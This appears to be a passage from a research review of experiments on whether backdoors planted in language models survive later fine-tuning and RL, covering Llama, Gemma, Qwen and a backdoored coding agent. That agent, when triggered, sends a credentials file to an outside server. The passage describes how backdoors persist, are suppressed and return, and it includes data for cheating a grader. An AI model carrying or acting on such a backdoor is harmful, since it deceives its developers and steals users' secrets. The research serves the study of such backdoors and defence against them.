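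Ordinary SFT failed to remove the triggered behavior from four of the five models. This fits the overlap view rather better than the 2024 result does, because the target answers came from a different model. Llama would have worded them differently, so the residual error was not zero and training changed the weights, but the triggered behavior mostly remained.

Some other results were the opposite of the 2024 findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable in both sizes of Llama. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller model than from the larger one, although the researchers call this weak evidence and note that the 2024 team compared model sizes only for RL. The number of training steps used to plant the backdoor doesn't explain the pattern either. Of the five models, the one where the backdoor was most durable had by far the fewest steps, 778 compared with nearly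 2,800 for the other 8B model.

The replication used Llama, which had already gone through safety training, while the original used Claude models that had not. This difference might matter, as might the choice of optimizer, which is unknown for the 2024 original. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside. Neither view of persistence accounts for optimizers or distillation, yet both could affect whether the same backdoor survives the same later training.

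### Pirate training

The pirate results are the clearest evidence against the simple overlap view, that a behavior survives training that never triggers it. The pirate training data had no overlap with the backdoor data, but the backdoor disappeared from all three 70B models. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate generalized to prompts with the trigger, so the models answered those like a pirate instead of printing the insult.

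On the 70B models, pirate SFT worked better than ordinary SFT despite a lower learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁴ against 5 × 10⁻⁴), so learning rates do not explain the difference. Both methods used the same prompts, but the target answers in pirate SFT were further from what the model already said. A model that already gives helpful answers has little to learn from more of them, whereas pirate speech requires a large change on every prompt, so the residual was large. Triggered prompts contain the same sort of questions as the rest, so the tangent kernel between the two kinds of prompt was presumably not small.

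This also counts against the comparison with grue. The pirate data was equally consistent with "always talk like a pirate" and "talk like a pirate unless the trigger appears". A learner that revised its behavior only in response to contrary evidence would have kept the exception. The network mostly lost it, apparently because the new style spread to triggered prompts through shared weights.

Pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, however, as stages (b) and (c) did in the two-weight model. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the insult came back, although no prompt in either stage contained the trigger and nothing had rewarded the insult since it was planted. It came back even when the researchers had let pirate training adjust every weight in the model and used only an adapter to restore normal speech, so pirate training probably had not just added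 a removable layer to an otherwise unchanged model.

The continued-reinforcement view has trouble explaining why the insult returned. The insult had survived two rounds of training in a form that no test of the model's outputs would have detected, and it reappeared without being rewarded. A defender of the view could correctly reply that these runs were short and involved no reorganization of the network. The replication can't show how a sudden change in the way the model computes its answers would have affected the suppressed backdoor.

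Sometimes the triggered insult rate fell, occasionally to zero, and then rose again as SFT continued on the same data. To see how common this was, the researchers ran ordinary SFT on copies of the 70B models taken at various points in the planting, from 100 steps onward. The insult returned in several of these runs. Copies with more planting generally had more durable backdoors. A spike in the training loss sometimes accompanied the return, and high learning rates were not the only cause. The insult returned much less often with pirate training.

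The researchers don't know the mechanism. One guess is that the first large updates disrupt the network's normal answers and suppress the triggered ones too, and that both recover later in the same run as training settles. Whatever the cause, a developer who stopped when the rate reached zero would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### The learning rate and the cost to the model

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the insult from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have succeeded. If only the distance the weights moved mattered, training at a third of the rate should have taken about three times as many steps. The researchers report that, in general, higher learning rates remove backdoors better even when the product of rate and number of steps is the same.

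The first-order rule can't explain this. It predicts that many small steps have the same effect as fewer, larger steps covering the same distance, as long as all the steps are small enough. The extra effect of large steps must come from what the rule leaves out, such as curvature, random variation between batches, or brief instability. So large steps may weaken a behavior even when it has almost no gradient overlap with the later data.

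High rates also damage other abilities. The 70B models lost a fairly large part of their scores while the researchers removed the backdoor. Some of the loss on instruction following is an artifact, since a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers expect that further training would recover most of the remaining loss without bringing back the insult, but they did not test this in the replication.

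In the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, neither ordinary SFT nor pirate training removed it, either with an adapter trained at 10⁻³ or with all the weights trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵. When the full-weight rate was raised to 5 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the triggered rate to about 50 percent, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent. Training can evidently damage skills that developers want to keep before it removes a backdoor.

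### A backdoor made of political views

A separate experiment came closer to the case in which the later training teaches nothing new. Researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 300 multiple-choice political questions so that it gave conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. They also told the model in its instructions that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users who were certain to agree. The trigger was therefore the user's political leaning, which the model had to infer from a short self-description. After this training, the model gave the matching answer a probability of more than 0.99 for both kinds of user.

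The researchers then trained the model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, with liberal answers as the targets. The trigger never appeared, and the model already gave the target answer a probability of 0.998, so both of the conditions under which the overlap view predicts survival seemed to hold. The results depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Fall in conservative answers to conservative users, in percentage points |
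|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 88.5 |
| 10⁻⁵, model planted with a different random seed | 57.7 |
| 10⁻⁵, political roles reversed | 95.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.8 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, political roles reversed | 43.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 |

At the highest learning rate, the planted behavior fell from nearly 100 percent to about 12 percent. At a tenth of that rate, on the same examples, it hardly changed. The researchers attribute much of the drop to a spike in the loss around step 60, which did not occur at the lowest rate. During a spike, the model briefly does badly on questions it had already mastered, so its residual error is no longer close to zero and its updates are large.

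Part of the effect may simply be small, consistent updates adding up across closely related prompts. Tripling the learning rate removed about four times as much of the behavior, and raising it tenfold removed between 12 and 18 times as much, which is only somewhat more than proportional. The residual was only 0.002, but it was toward the liberal answer on all 2,400 examples. The triggered and untriggered prompts also had the same format and contained the same sort of question, so the kernel between them was probably large.

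The Gemma result is a problem for more than the simple form of the overlap view. Good performance on the later data was supposed to keep the gradient overlap close to zero, but here the small remaining overlap was still too large to leave the planted behavior intact. The view still holds if it concerns the actual overlap, added up over all of training and adjusted for step size. But then checking that the trigger is absent from the training data and that the model already answers correctly is not enough to predict whether the behavior will survive.

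This time, the later training did negligible damage to the model's other abilities. Planting the behavior had lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57.4 to 53.6 percent. After the later training reduced the behavior by 57.7 points, the score was 54.8 percent, so general damage to the model does not explain the reduction.

The same researchers tried a form of adversarial training and got nearly the opposite of the 2024 result. They wrote profiles of users who like guns, many of whom could easily have been liberals, and trained the model to give these users liberal answers. After training on 16 such examples, the model answered clearly conservative users as intended about 85 percent of the time, and 800 examples raised this to 99 percent. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, which suggests that training had partly disabled its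 ability to detect the trigger.

The kind of trigger may explain the contrast. A model can learn to distinguish an exact string from every near miss, but political leaning is a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a detail such as gun ownership marks someone as conservative. The comparison is also heavily confounded, because the models differed greatly in size and the Gemma researchers used SFT where the 2024 team used RL.

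### Fifteen backdoors

Results from two models and a handful of settings could easily be due to chance. Researchers from the group behind the Llama replication then tested fifteen combinations of trigger and behavior, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviors included insulting the user, declaring love for the user, mentioning cats, refusing to help, bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and answering in Spanish. For each combination, they compared how much of the behavior later training removed with how much of the model's mathematical ability it destroyed.

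Persistence depended most on how the researchers installed the behavior. The weakest backdoors existed only as a standing instruction, such as a system prompt (text that the developer places ahead of the user's message) telling the model to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appears. Pirate training removed these backdoors from the model without reducing its mathematics performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed and so gave it no useful information.

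They then left the instruction out during the later training and put it back only for the test. Pirate training now did little, but training the model to give normal answers when asked to talk like a pirate succeeded. This presumably taught the model to disregard instructions, and the backdoor depended on following one. The training data never contained the trigger, the behavior or the instruction that linked them, but it overlapped with a skill that the behavior needed.

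Backdoors that the researchers trained into the weights lasted longer. Those planted by adjusting all the weights were much more durable than those planted with an adapter, and higher-rank adapters came closer to the full-weight result. A low-rank adapter makes a relatively simple change to the network, which may be easier for later training to cancel. For the most durable models, pirate training had reduced the planted behavior by only about 25 percent on average by the time it had lowered the mathematics score by 10 percent. Ordinary question-and-answer SFT was noticeably less effective than pirate training, as it had been in the earlier replication.

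Backdoors were more durable when the trigger was an open request for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was arbitrary. Gradient overlap could explain this, although the researchers did not test it. Most ordinary training examples teach a model to do what the user asks, so they would reinforce this kind of backdoor even if they never mention cats.

Several things that might have made a backdoor more durable did not do so reliably:

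- Longer planting had helped with the 70B insult models, but past a certain point it made no difference to these fifteen.
- Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable, as in the Llama replication and contrary to the 2024 result.
- Larger models were mostly a little more durable in one comparison, which covered two backdoors and models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When the researchers raised the learning rate for both planting and removal, the pattern vanished.
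- The SOAP optimizer did not make backdoors harder to remove in general. Models planted with it did keep more of their other abilities during the later training, for reasons the researchers could not identify.
- Removing weight decay from the planting had no noticeable effect. This says nothing about whether decay during a long later stage would slowly wear a backdoor away.
- Arbitrary and meaningful triggers did about equally well, and so did fixed and open-ended behaviors. Nasty behaviors may have lasted slightly longer than pleasant ones, but the researchers had too few cases to be confident.

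Timing has no clear role in these results. The researchers planted every backdoor shortly before they tried to remove it, and none of the later training deliberately rewarded the planted behavior. Yet some backdoors disappeared without harming the model's other abilities, while others remained even after the model had lost some of its mathematical ability. The method of planting, the content of the later data and the size of the training steps explain much more of the variation.

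### Restoring the model's own answers

If pirate training only suppresses a backdoor, repairing the model afterwards might bring it back. A follow-up experiment planted the same fifteen backdoors in a larger Qwen model, applied pirate training, and then trained briefly on normal answers that the backdoored model had produced earlier. This restored much of the lost mathematical ability, and the planted behavior mostly did not return. The best results came after about ten steps, or 320 examples.

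This seems at odds with the Llama result, where training the model to talk normally revived the insult. The difference may be entirely due to how short the most successful repair was. A few hundred examples might be enough to restore a broad skill but not to undo the suppression. Alternatively, pirate training may have erased some of these backdoors more thoroughly. When the researchers continued the repair past ten steps on some of the backdoors, removal seemed to decline somewhat from its peak, which slightly favors the first explanation.

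Nearly all the successful removals in these Llama and Qwen experiments used target answers from another model. SebastianP, one of the researchers, has not tried removing the backdoors with answers that the model generates as it trains, but guesses that such training, and RL in particular, would be much less effective. The overlap view supports this guess, because a model already assigns high probability to its own untriggered answers, so training on them leaves little residual error to spread to the triggered prompts. Results from the 2024 models are also consistent with it, since SFT removed slightly more of their planted behavior than RL did. If a developer relies mainly on RL after pretraining, a planted backdoor should therefore last longer than the pirate experiments suggest.

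## Can training change an ordinary model's behavior on inputs it never sees?

Researchers usually plant backdoors just before they try to remove them, so results about backdoors may not apply to behavior that nobody planted. Xu and colleagues mostly studied behavior they had not planted. They chose prompts on which a production language model already behaved as they wanted, trained it further on those prompts and tested it on different ones. In many cases, its behavior on the different prompts changed.

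### Behavior-compatible training

The researchers call this behavior-compatible training. Each experiment involves an initial rule, which the model follows at the start, and an alternate rule. The two agree on the training prompts and disagree on the test prompts. If the model follows the alternate rule on the test prompts after training, transfer has occurred. (Riemer and colleagues used the same word differently, for gradients that help each other.)

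In one setting, every training prompt tells the model to respond according to the metadata, gives the language tag "English" and asks an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. The test prompts have the same form, but the tag is "Spanish". The initial rule is to obey the tag, and the alternate rule is to answer in English whatever the tag is. Both rules fit the training data equally well.

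Most of the experiments used Qwen 235B, a large open model from Alibaba. In the main examples, the model behaved as wanted on at least 95 percent of the training prompts before training, and training did not raise that figure.

The team compared four kinds of training, which differ in how much residual error they leave:

- In off-policy SFT, the model imitates answers from another model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Differences in wording leave a residual error even when both models answer in the right language.
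- In self-distillation, the model imitates answers that it wrote itself before training. The residual errors then average out to zero at the start.
- The two kinds of RL both used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, but they had different reward functions. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, GRPO learns nothing from the comparison.

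A badly damaged model might also stop obeying a language tag, so transfer counted only if the model kept more than 90 percent of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Prompted by a comment from Nostalgebraist, the researchers also required the model to keep more than 90 percent of its score on both Olympiads, a set of hard mathematics problems, and FollowBench, a test of instruction following. Self-distillation looked better under the stricter rule because it does less damage to the model. The other broad conclusions did not change.

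### The language tag

After off-policy SFT on prompts tagged "English", Qwen answered in English even when the tag was "Spanish". Neither the original Qwen nor its teacher, GPT-4o mini, would have done this, so training produced a new behavior rather than passing on a hidden habit of the teacher's.

The result depended heavily on which languages appeared in training:

| Tags in the training prompts | Tag in the test prompts | Behavior after training |
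|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answers in English |
| Spanish | English | Still obeys the tag |
| English, French or German, chosen at random | Spanish | Still obeys the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English, chosen at random | Spanish | Answers in some form of English |

In the third row, Spanish is as absent from the training data as in the first, yet the model still obeys the Spanish tag. A model trained on three languages has to keep using the tag to answer the training prompts correctly, and whatever it uses to process "French" presumably also processes "Spanish". The researchers call this internal diversity, meaning that the training data requires the relevant behavior in several forms. The fourth row shows that having several tags is not enough, because a model can answer adequately in English under all three of that row's tags without relying much on which one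 it is given.

The second row is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that Qwen saw much more English than Spanish in its original training, but they find this explanation unsatisfying, and a companion note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, gives some reason to agree. In that note, the model was instructed in Spanish to answer in Spanish if a flag was 0 and in English otherwise. Training at a high learning rate with the flag always at 0 made the model much more likely to answer in Spanish when the flag was 1, so the shift is not always toward English.

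Transfer also occurred in settings without tags. A model trained on school mathematics problems with an instruction to answer correctly still answered correctly when a test prompt told it to play a careless student and make a mistake. In a setting adapted from Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained to answer in English in capital letters still did so when the instructions asked for Spanish in capitals. The training prompts in the original experiment asked for Spanish. When Xu and colleagues trained on such prompts, transfer occurred only if the system prompt was also written in Spanish.

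Small changes could reverse the outcome. Training a model to mention plants on request made it mention plants when the test prompt asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not stop it from mentioning cats. It seems hard to predict both results from a description of the data.

### Flags

Behavior transferred most reliably when the prompt stated a rule with two branches. A typical prompt tells the model to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise, and then gives the flag. In training, the flag is always 0. After off-policy SFT, the model almost always kept mentioning elephants when the flag was 1, despite the instruction to mention cats. The same happened with number thresholds, and with a rule to write like a seven-year-old in 2025 and formally in any other year.

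To check that the two-branch format was responsible, the team took threshold settings they had written for another project before considering this question. They rewrote each one so that the training prompt gave a direct instruction, such as to refuse to write a haiku, and the opposite instruction appeared only in the test prompt. The rewritten versions transferred much less often, though the researchers were surprised that they transferred at all. Self-distillation in particular did noticeably better on the original threshold versions.

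The year rule resembles the 2024 coding backdoor, which survived safety training in which every prompt gave the year as 2023. But Anthropic's researchers trained their rule into the weights, while Qwen's rule was in the prompt each time. In the experiments with fifteen backdoors, the versions that existed only as a standing instruction were also the easiest to remove. The flag results are therefore a poor guide to how long trained behavior will last.

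Flag prompts for training and testing are also nearly identical as strings of text, and this similarity seems to matter more than their meaning. The evidence comes from experiments on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model associates it with the request and doesn't show it otherwise. The team trained a smaller Qwen model on 1,073 answers that cheated the grader. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the model cheated much less in tests that told it not to. When the prompts used a flag to make the request, the method worked no better than leaving the request out, and perhaps worse. Rewording or deleting the test prompt made the flag version about as effective as the others. Swapping the order of the two branches helped moderately.

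*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes an apparently opposite effect. When training prompts share a consistent pattern, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, a model can learn a new behavior only for prompts with that pattern. The two findings may be compatible, because a test prompt with one character changed still matches the pattern and produces the newly trained behavior, while a reworded prompt no longer matches. If so, the model that always mentions elephants might still obey a flag in a reworded prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore advise anyone who studies flags to also test paraphrased prompts.

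### Training methods, learning rates and model size

All four kinds of training caused transfer in some settings. Off-policy SFT did so most often, as expected if the residual error matters, and the two kinds of RL tended to cause transfer in the same settings. The team did not choose its settings at random, so the proportion that showed transfer doesn't generalize to other settings, though the ranking of the methods probably does.

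Work on forgetting gives some independent support for the weaker effect of RL. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that on-policy RL, which trains a model on answers it has just produced, can reduce forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that GRPO preserved earlier abilities better than on-policy self-distillation, which drifted further and sometimes collapsed. The comparison with Xu and colleagues' work is loose, because they used a fixed set of old answers, while this version of self-distillation gives the model a fresh training signal on its new answers.

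The learning rate mattered here as it did for the Llama backdoors. In the companion note, the team trained small adapters on batches of 32 examples at rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. In some settings, a rate ten times lower would have needed more than sixty times as many steps to remove the initial behavior, if it could remove it at all. In the most extreme settings, it would have needed more than five hundred times as many. The number of steps needed to halve the initial behavior also varied across runs with the same examples in a different order, by nearly a factor of four in the least stable setting.

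Because the 2024 experiment had found backdoors more durable in larger models, the team expected transfer to be rarer in them. Within the Qwen family, transfer instead became less likely as models got smaller. The team is not certain of this trend, since the best learning rate for this kind of training may vary with size in ways they did not test. Earlier results on size also conflict, and size may be a poor predictor of durability. Developers can't assume from these experiments that a larger model will keep its untrained behaviors better.

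### Is this just general damage?

Nostalgebraist suggested a less remarkable explanation for the results. Off-policy training may make models worse at following instructions in general, and ignoring a Spanish tag would be one example.

The objection drew on *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines on ways of training smaller models. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts and then trained the same model on those answers. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests this happens because the answers match the model only on average, so each batch still moves the weights a little. The model would then drift away from the version that wrote the data, and the data would match it less and less.

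If this happens even with a model's own answers, answers from GPT-4o mini should do more harm. The objection would also explain the weaker results from RL, though as Nostalgebraist acknowledged, it can't explain the transfer that RL did cause.

Xu and colleagues had already tried the apparent remedy of replacing 90 percent of the training data with ordinary instruction-following examples from two public collections, and transfer still occurred. Dilution alone would have made training take ten times as many steps. Most runs needed fewer, so each remaining original example had more effect than before, for reasons the team does not know. But Nostalgebraist pointed out that the added examples were also written by other models, so they could have contributed to the general damage while teaching instruction following.

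In reply, the researchers conceded that some runs at high learning rates had done more damage than they would like. They also pointed to many cases of transfer at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where they did not expect the explanation to apply, and added the FollowBench condition. Most models that showed transfer at high rates were still roughly as capable as before. When a model had lost ability, as few as ten examples of correct answers often restored most of it without bringing back much of the initial behavior.

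*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* makes broad damage to instruction following look even less likely. It reports training several models on another model's answers to everyday questions. Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, while scores on long mathematics problems sometimes fell sharply. The researchers think the models had adopted the other model's style of reasoning and were bad at using it. In one test, they labeled half the training data "mode A" and the rest "mode B", and put the other model's answers only in mode B. Afterwards the models were worse only in mode B. As with the three language tags, a network that has to treat two contexts differently during training can keep what it learns in one from affecting the other.

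The table of language tags seems to me the best answer to the objection. Training on English tags alone made the model ignore the Spanish tag, but training on a mixture of English, French and German tags did not. General damage should not depend much on which of these tags are used in training, or on whether the words to mention are plants or elephants. Some loss of instruction following may make transfer easier, but it doesn't explain which instructions the model stops following.

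### Three explanations

Xu and colleagues propose three explanations and are not satisfied with any of them.

The first is regularization, meaning any pressure during training towards smaller weights or simpler solutions. Suppose a linear formula predicts an output from several inputs, and one input has the same value in every training example. The formula can fit the data without that input, so a penalty on large weights drives its weight to zero. When the input later varies, it has no effect on the output. A flag that is always 0 is in a similar position. But the researchers argue that regularization should also wear away the many other parts of a network that the training prompts don't use, and yet the model's knowledge and mathematical ability mostly survive.

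Literal weight decay would also be far too slow to explain the results in runs of this length. The companion note describes training only an adapter, so decay would shrink the adapter and move the model back towards its original behavior. If regularization is the explanation, it has to be a subtler bias in the training process towards simple solutions.

The second explanation is that the alternate rule saves work. If the tag is set to English in every prompt, always responding in English is easier than checking the tag. If the tag varies, the model has to check it anyway, so obeying a new value takes no extra work. This explanation fits the effect of varied training well, but the researchers have no account of how training would detect or reward the saved work. SFT also trains the model to match one particular model's choice of words, not just to use English, and nobody can say in advance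 whether ignoring the tag would make that easier.

The third explanation is that ignoring the instruction lowers the training loss. A model that uses formatting instructions might have a small chance of misreading one and answering in capitals when told not to. Ignoring them altogether would remove that risk. Researchers can test this explanation before any training by deleting the instruction from the prompts and checking whether the model then predicts the target answers better. If it does, training should teach the model to act as if similar instructions were always missing.

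This explanation is incomplete, because self-distillation also causes transfer. A model's own probabilities already predict its own answers as well as possible, so on average no change of rule could lower the loss. The researchers also found no strong relation between the shape of the loss curve and whether transfer occurred. The batch-to-batch noise that Thinking Machines describes could still move the weights, most freely in directions that don't affect the training answers. Such movement could make the model ignore the tag, but it could also make it forget chemistry, so the noise explanation has the same problem as the regularization one.

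The team's best guess is that no short theory covers all the cases. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* offers a way to describe what training changes, though not why. It treats a model as a mixture of conditional policies and argues that training may change which policy the model expresses while leaving the policies themselves intact. If so, Qwen would have kept the ability to obey a Spanish tag but stopped using it, which would be suppression. In that paper, RL selects whichever policy earns the most reward in training. But obeying the tag and always speaking English earn the same reward on English tags, so something else must determine which one the model expresses.

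### Missing data and missing gradients

The overlap view's third premise was that the gradient overlap is close to zero if later training never triggers a behavior and the model already does well on the examples it sees. These experiments met both conditions by the checks a developer would normally run. No training prompt carried a Spanish tag, and the model answered in the right language at least 95 percent of the time. Its response to the Spanish tag changed anyway, so the premise is false as a general rule.

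The output formula from the two-weight model suggests why training can change behavior on unseen inputs even when the data overlap is zero. Neither factor in the formula, the tangent kernel or the residual error, is zero here. The kernel between a prompt tagged "Spanish" and one tagged "English" is probably large because the prompts share nearly all their text. There is also residual error, because a model can choose the right language every time while still differing from GPT-4o mini on almost every sentence.

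These results don't support the claim that behavior fades for lack of reinforcement. Qwen stopped obeying Spanish tags after training on only English ones, but kept obeying English tags after training on only Spanish ones. Neither run reinforced the behavior being tested, so a lack of reinforcement can't explain the different outcomes.

Self-distillation is hard to explain even with a more careful version of the overlap view. At the start of training, the gradient averaged over the model's own answers is zero, so its overlap with any behavior is also zero. The first-order rule therefore predicts no change, yet the model switched rules in some settings. A single measurement before training would have missed this. Tracking the overlap on individual batches as the weights changed might have caught it, but Xu and colleagues recorded behavior, not gradients.

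## Does measured gradient overlap predict what survives?

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, measured how closely the gradient of ordinary training aligned with the gradient for the backdoor, and then ran the ordinary training to see how much of the backdoor survived. The overlap helped predict survival, but so did how strongly the model had initially learned the backdoor.

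### Clean training of a backdoored coding agent

The study concerns a developer who builds a coding agent on somebody else's model. The agent fixes a reported bug over many turns by reading files, running commands and editing code. The developer trains the model further on successful bug fixes, unaware that the supplier has planted a backdoor. In the experiments, a certain comment in the code or the task description triggered the backdoor, which made the agent run a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server.

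The researchers used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Clean SFT consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes. None of the records contained the trigger or came from a task used to plant the command. The researchers then ran 150 updates of RL with GRPO. The agent scored 1 for fixing the bug, 0 for producing no patch, and between 0 and 1 for a failed patch, depending on how closely it resembled the correct one. At each stage, the researchers counted how often the model gave the planted command on 100 prompts containing the trigger.

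| Model | Overlap with clean data | Backdoor strength | Planted command before SFT | After clean SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | −0.121 | 9.5 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | −0.079 | 10.9 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | −0.135 | 10.0 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean SFT removed most of the behavior, while RL changed the result on at most one prompt in a hundred. (The rate also went up and down during SFT, so the decline was not steady.)

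The data overlap was zero in all three models, but the gradient overlap was negative, so a step of training on clean bug fixes made the planted command slightly less likely. This seems natural, because prompts with and without the trigger are almost the same, and the model learns from the clean records to continue such prompts with a normal command.

The negative overlap means that later training was pushing against the behavior, and both views predict erosion in that case. Without the gradient measurements, the fall from 100 percent would have looked like good evidence for the continued-reinforcement view, because the command had mostly disappeared after 3,000 updates that never rewarded it.

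The researchers measured overlap on a separate set of clean records, which stood in for the developer's own training data, which an outside supplier would not have. Both sets came from the same collection of coding tasks, so their gradients are probably similar, but the overlap figures are not direct measurements of the training that eroded the backdoor.

The exact survival rates also deserve some caution. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the records differently and let some appear in more than one set, the 7B model still produced the planted command on 40 percent of triggered prompts after clean SFT, and the 3B model did so on 49 percent, six times the 3B rate in the table. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the 30B model, which went from solving 34 percent of the tasks in a standard coding test to 7 percent, so its survival rate may not be typical of a backdoor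 in an agent that works well.

### Overlap and strength

The overlap measure is the inner product from the first-order rule, divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. This is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. It still depends on the length of the clean gradient, so a model with larger gradients overall can get a larger score, and scores may not be strictly comparable across the three models.

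Strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss:

strength = −log(B + ε)

Here B is the average negative log-probability of the planted command on triggered prompts, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the formula defined when B is zero. For the 7B model, a strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, so the model assigned the whole command a probability of roughly 99.998 percent.

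When a probability is that close to one, the strength is almost the same as the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the command appears. A strength of 10.9 means odds of about 54,000 to 1, and 9.5 means about 13,000 to 1. An ordinary test can't detect the difference, because both models give the planted command every time. But later training has to push the 7B model further before the command stops being its most likely response.

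The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative overlap, and it kept more of the behavior than the other two. The 30B model had a somewhat stronger backdoor than the 3B model but a more negative overlap, and the two kept about the same amount. These results are consistent with both factors mattering, but three models of different sizes can't establish that.

Zhan and colleagues therefore took a single backdoored model, made variants of it that differed in strength and overlap, and put them all through the same clean SFT. This time, they measured the overlap on the data they then used for training. They trained each variant at least twice.

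Among variants of nearly equal strength, survival generally rose with overlap. This held in two separate groups, one with strengths around 12.9 and the other around 14.7, although the rise was interrupted in both. Other work on repeated fine-tuning links aligned gradients to the persistence of backdoors.

They also compared variants with near-zero overlap (−0.009 to 0.008). The first-order rule predicts almost no change in any of these. After clean SFT, the share of triggered prompts on which they gave the planted command ranged from 23 to 95 percent.

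So an overlap near zero at the start did not protect the weak variants. Either the overlap turned negative as the weights changed, or the changes in the weights damaged the variants through the curvature of the loss. The researchers measured the gradients only before training, so they can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, a stronger backdoor could weaken more before the test detected any change.

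Later training never rewarded the weak variants or the strong ones, yet some of the strong variants hardly faded. Lack of reward therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups, though a defender of the continued-reinforcement view might use it to explain why the weak variants faded.

Zhan and colleagues could control each factor only approximately, because changing one also changed the other a little, and they don't claim to have fully separated the two causes. The variants also came from the earlier version of the experiment, in which some records were shared between sets. All the results concern one kind of agent, one planted command and one training recipe.

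### More training on the same data

The researchers also continued clean SFT on the 7B model after the main experiment. Another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records lowered the rate of the planted command only from 20 to 17 percent. They also ran two separate continuations from a point near the end of that run. The rate was 16 percent after 800 updates on the same records and 2 percent after 3,100 updates on new records.

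Residual error is a likely explanation. The model had already seen the original records many times, and once it could reproduce them, they would have produced little gradient. The new records still produced errors, so training on them changed the weights again and removed most of what remained of the backdoor.

The comparison is imperfect because the new records showed failed bug fixes instead of successful ones, and the two continuations differed in length. The researchers also didn't test how much coding ability the model kept. Still, the behavior stayed at about the same level through thousands of updates that never rewarded it. Whether the model learned anything new from the training steps after planting predicted erosion better than the number of steps did.

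### Why did RL erode the backdoor less?

The table is weak evidence that RL is gentler than SFT, because the comparison is very uneven. SFT ran for 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and RL ran for 150 updates at no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷. The product of learning rate and number of updates was at least 2,000 times larger for SFT, so with an Adam-type optimizer, the weights probably moved much further in SFT.

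RL also always came after SFT, so it acted on whatever SFT had failed to remove. Continued SFT on the original records removed little of that remainder either, even at the full SFT learning rate. RL might have removed more if the researchers had run it first, on an intact backdoor, but they didn't try this.

Some independent evidence suggests that backdoors survive RL. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), which Zhan and colleagues cite, GRPO made backdoored agents better at their ordinary tasks and left the success of the attack essentially unchanged. Those agents performed tasks such as using websites, which differ from the tasks in Zhan and colleagues' study. Neither study compares RL with SFT at the same amount of weight change.

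A more basic difference is that RL scores only the answers the model produces, so if the planted command never appears among them, it is never scored.

That was probably the situation here. The RL tasks did not contain the trigger, and the models never gave the planted command in tests on 100 clean prompts, before or after RL. A test of that size can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand. But even if the command occasionally appeared during RL, sending a file elsewhere would have done little to lower the agent's reward beyond wasting a turn, because the reward depended on the final patch. The reward for fixing bugs had no penalty comparable to the low scores that Anthropic's preference model gave to insecure code.

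### How reward changes the rate of a behavior

A short derivation shows exactly what RL can and can't do by scoring answers. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a a probability p(a). A training step multiplies that probability by some factor ω(a), so

new p(a) = ω(a) × p(a)

The new probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of ω over the model's old answers is exactly 1.

Now pick a trait, such as mentioning cats, and let s(a) be 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. The average of s is the trait's rate. The rate after the step is the average of ω × s over the old answers, so the change is

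change in rate = average of (ω × s) − average of s

Since the average of ω is 1, we can multiply the last term by it without changing anything. The right-hand side is then the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance:

change in rate = Cov(ω, s)

This is exact. To bring in the reward, assume that the step makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward r exceeds the average reward r̄. Then ω = 1 + α(r − r̄), where α is a step size. (It measures movement in probabilities, so it isn't the learning rate η, which measures movement in weights.) Subtracting the constant r̄ doesn't affect a covariance, so

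change in rate ≈ α × Cov(r, s)

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers have the trait, and those answers get a mean reward of 0.7 while the others get 0.5. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance between trait and reward is the rate times one minus the rate times the difference in mean reward, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. With a step size of 1, the rate rises from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

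The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. For example, if the model tends to mention cats in its longer answers, and longer answers tend to be correct, mentions of cats will increase even if the scoring ignores cats.

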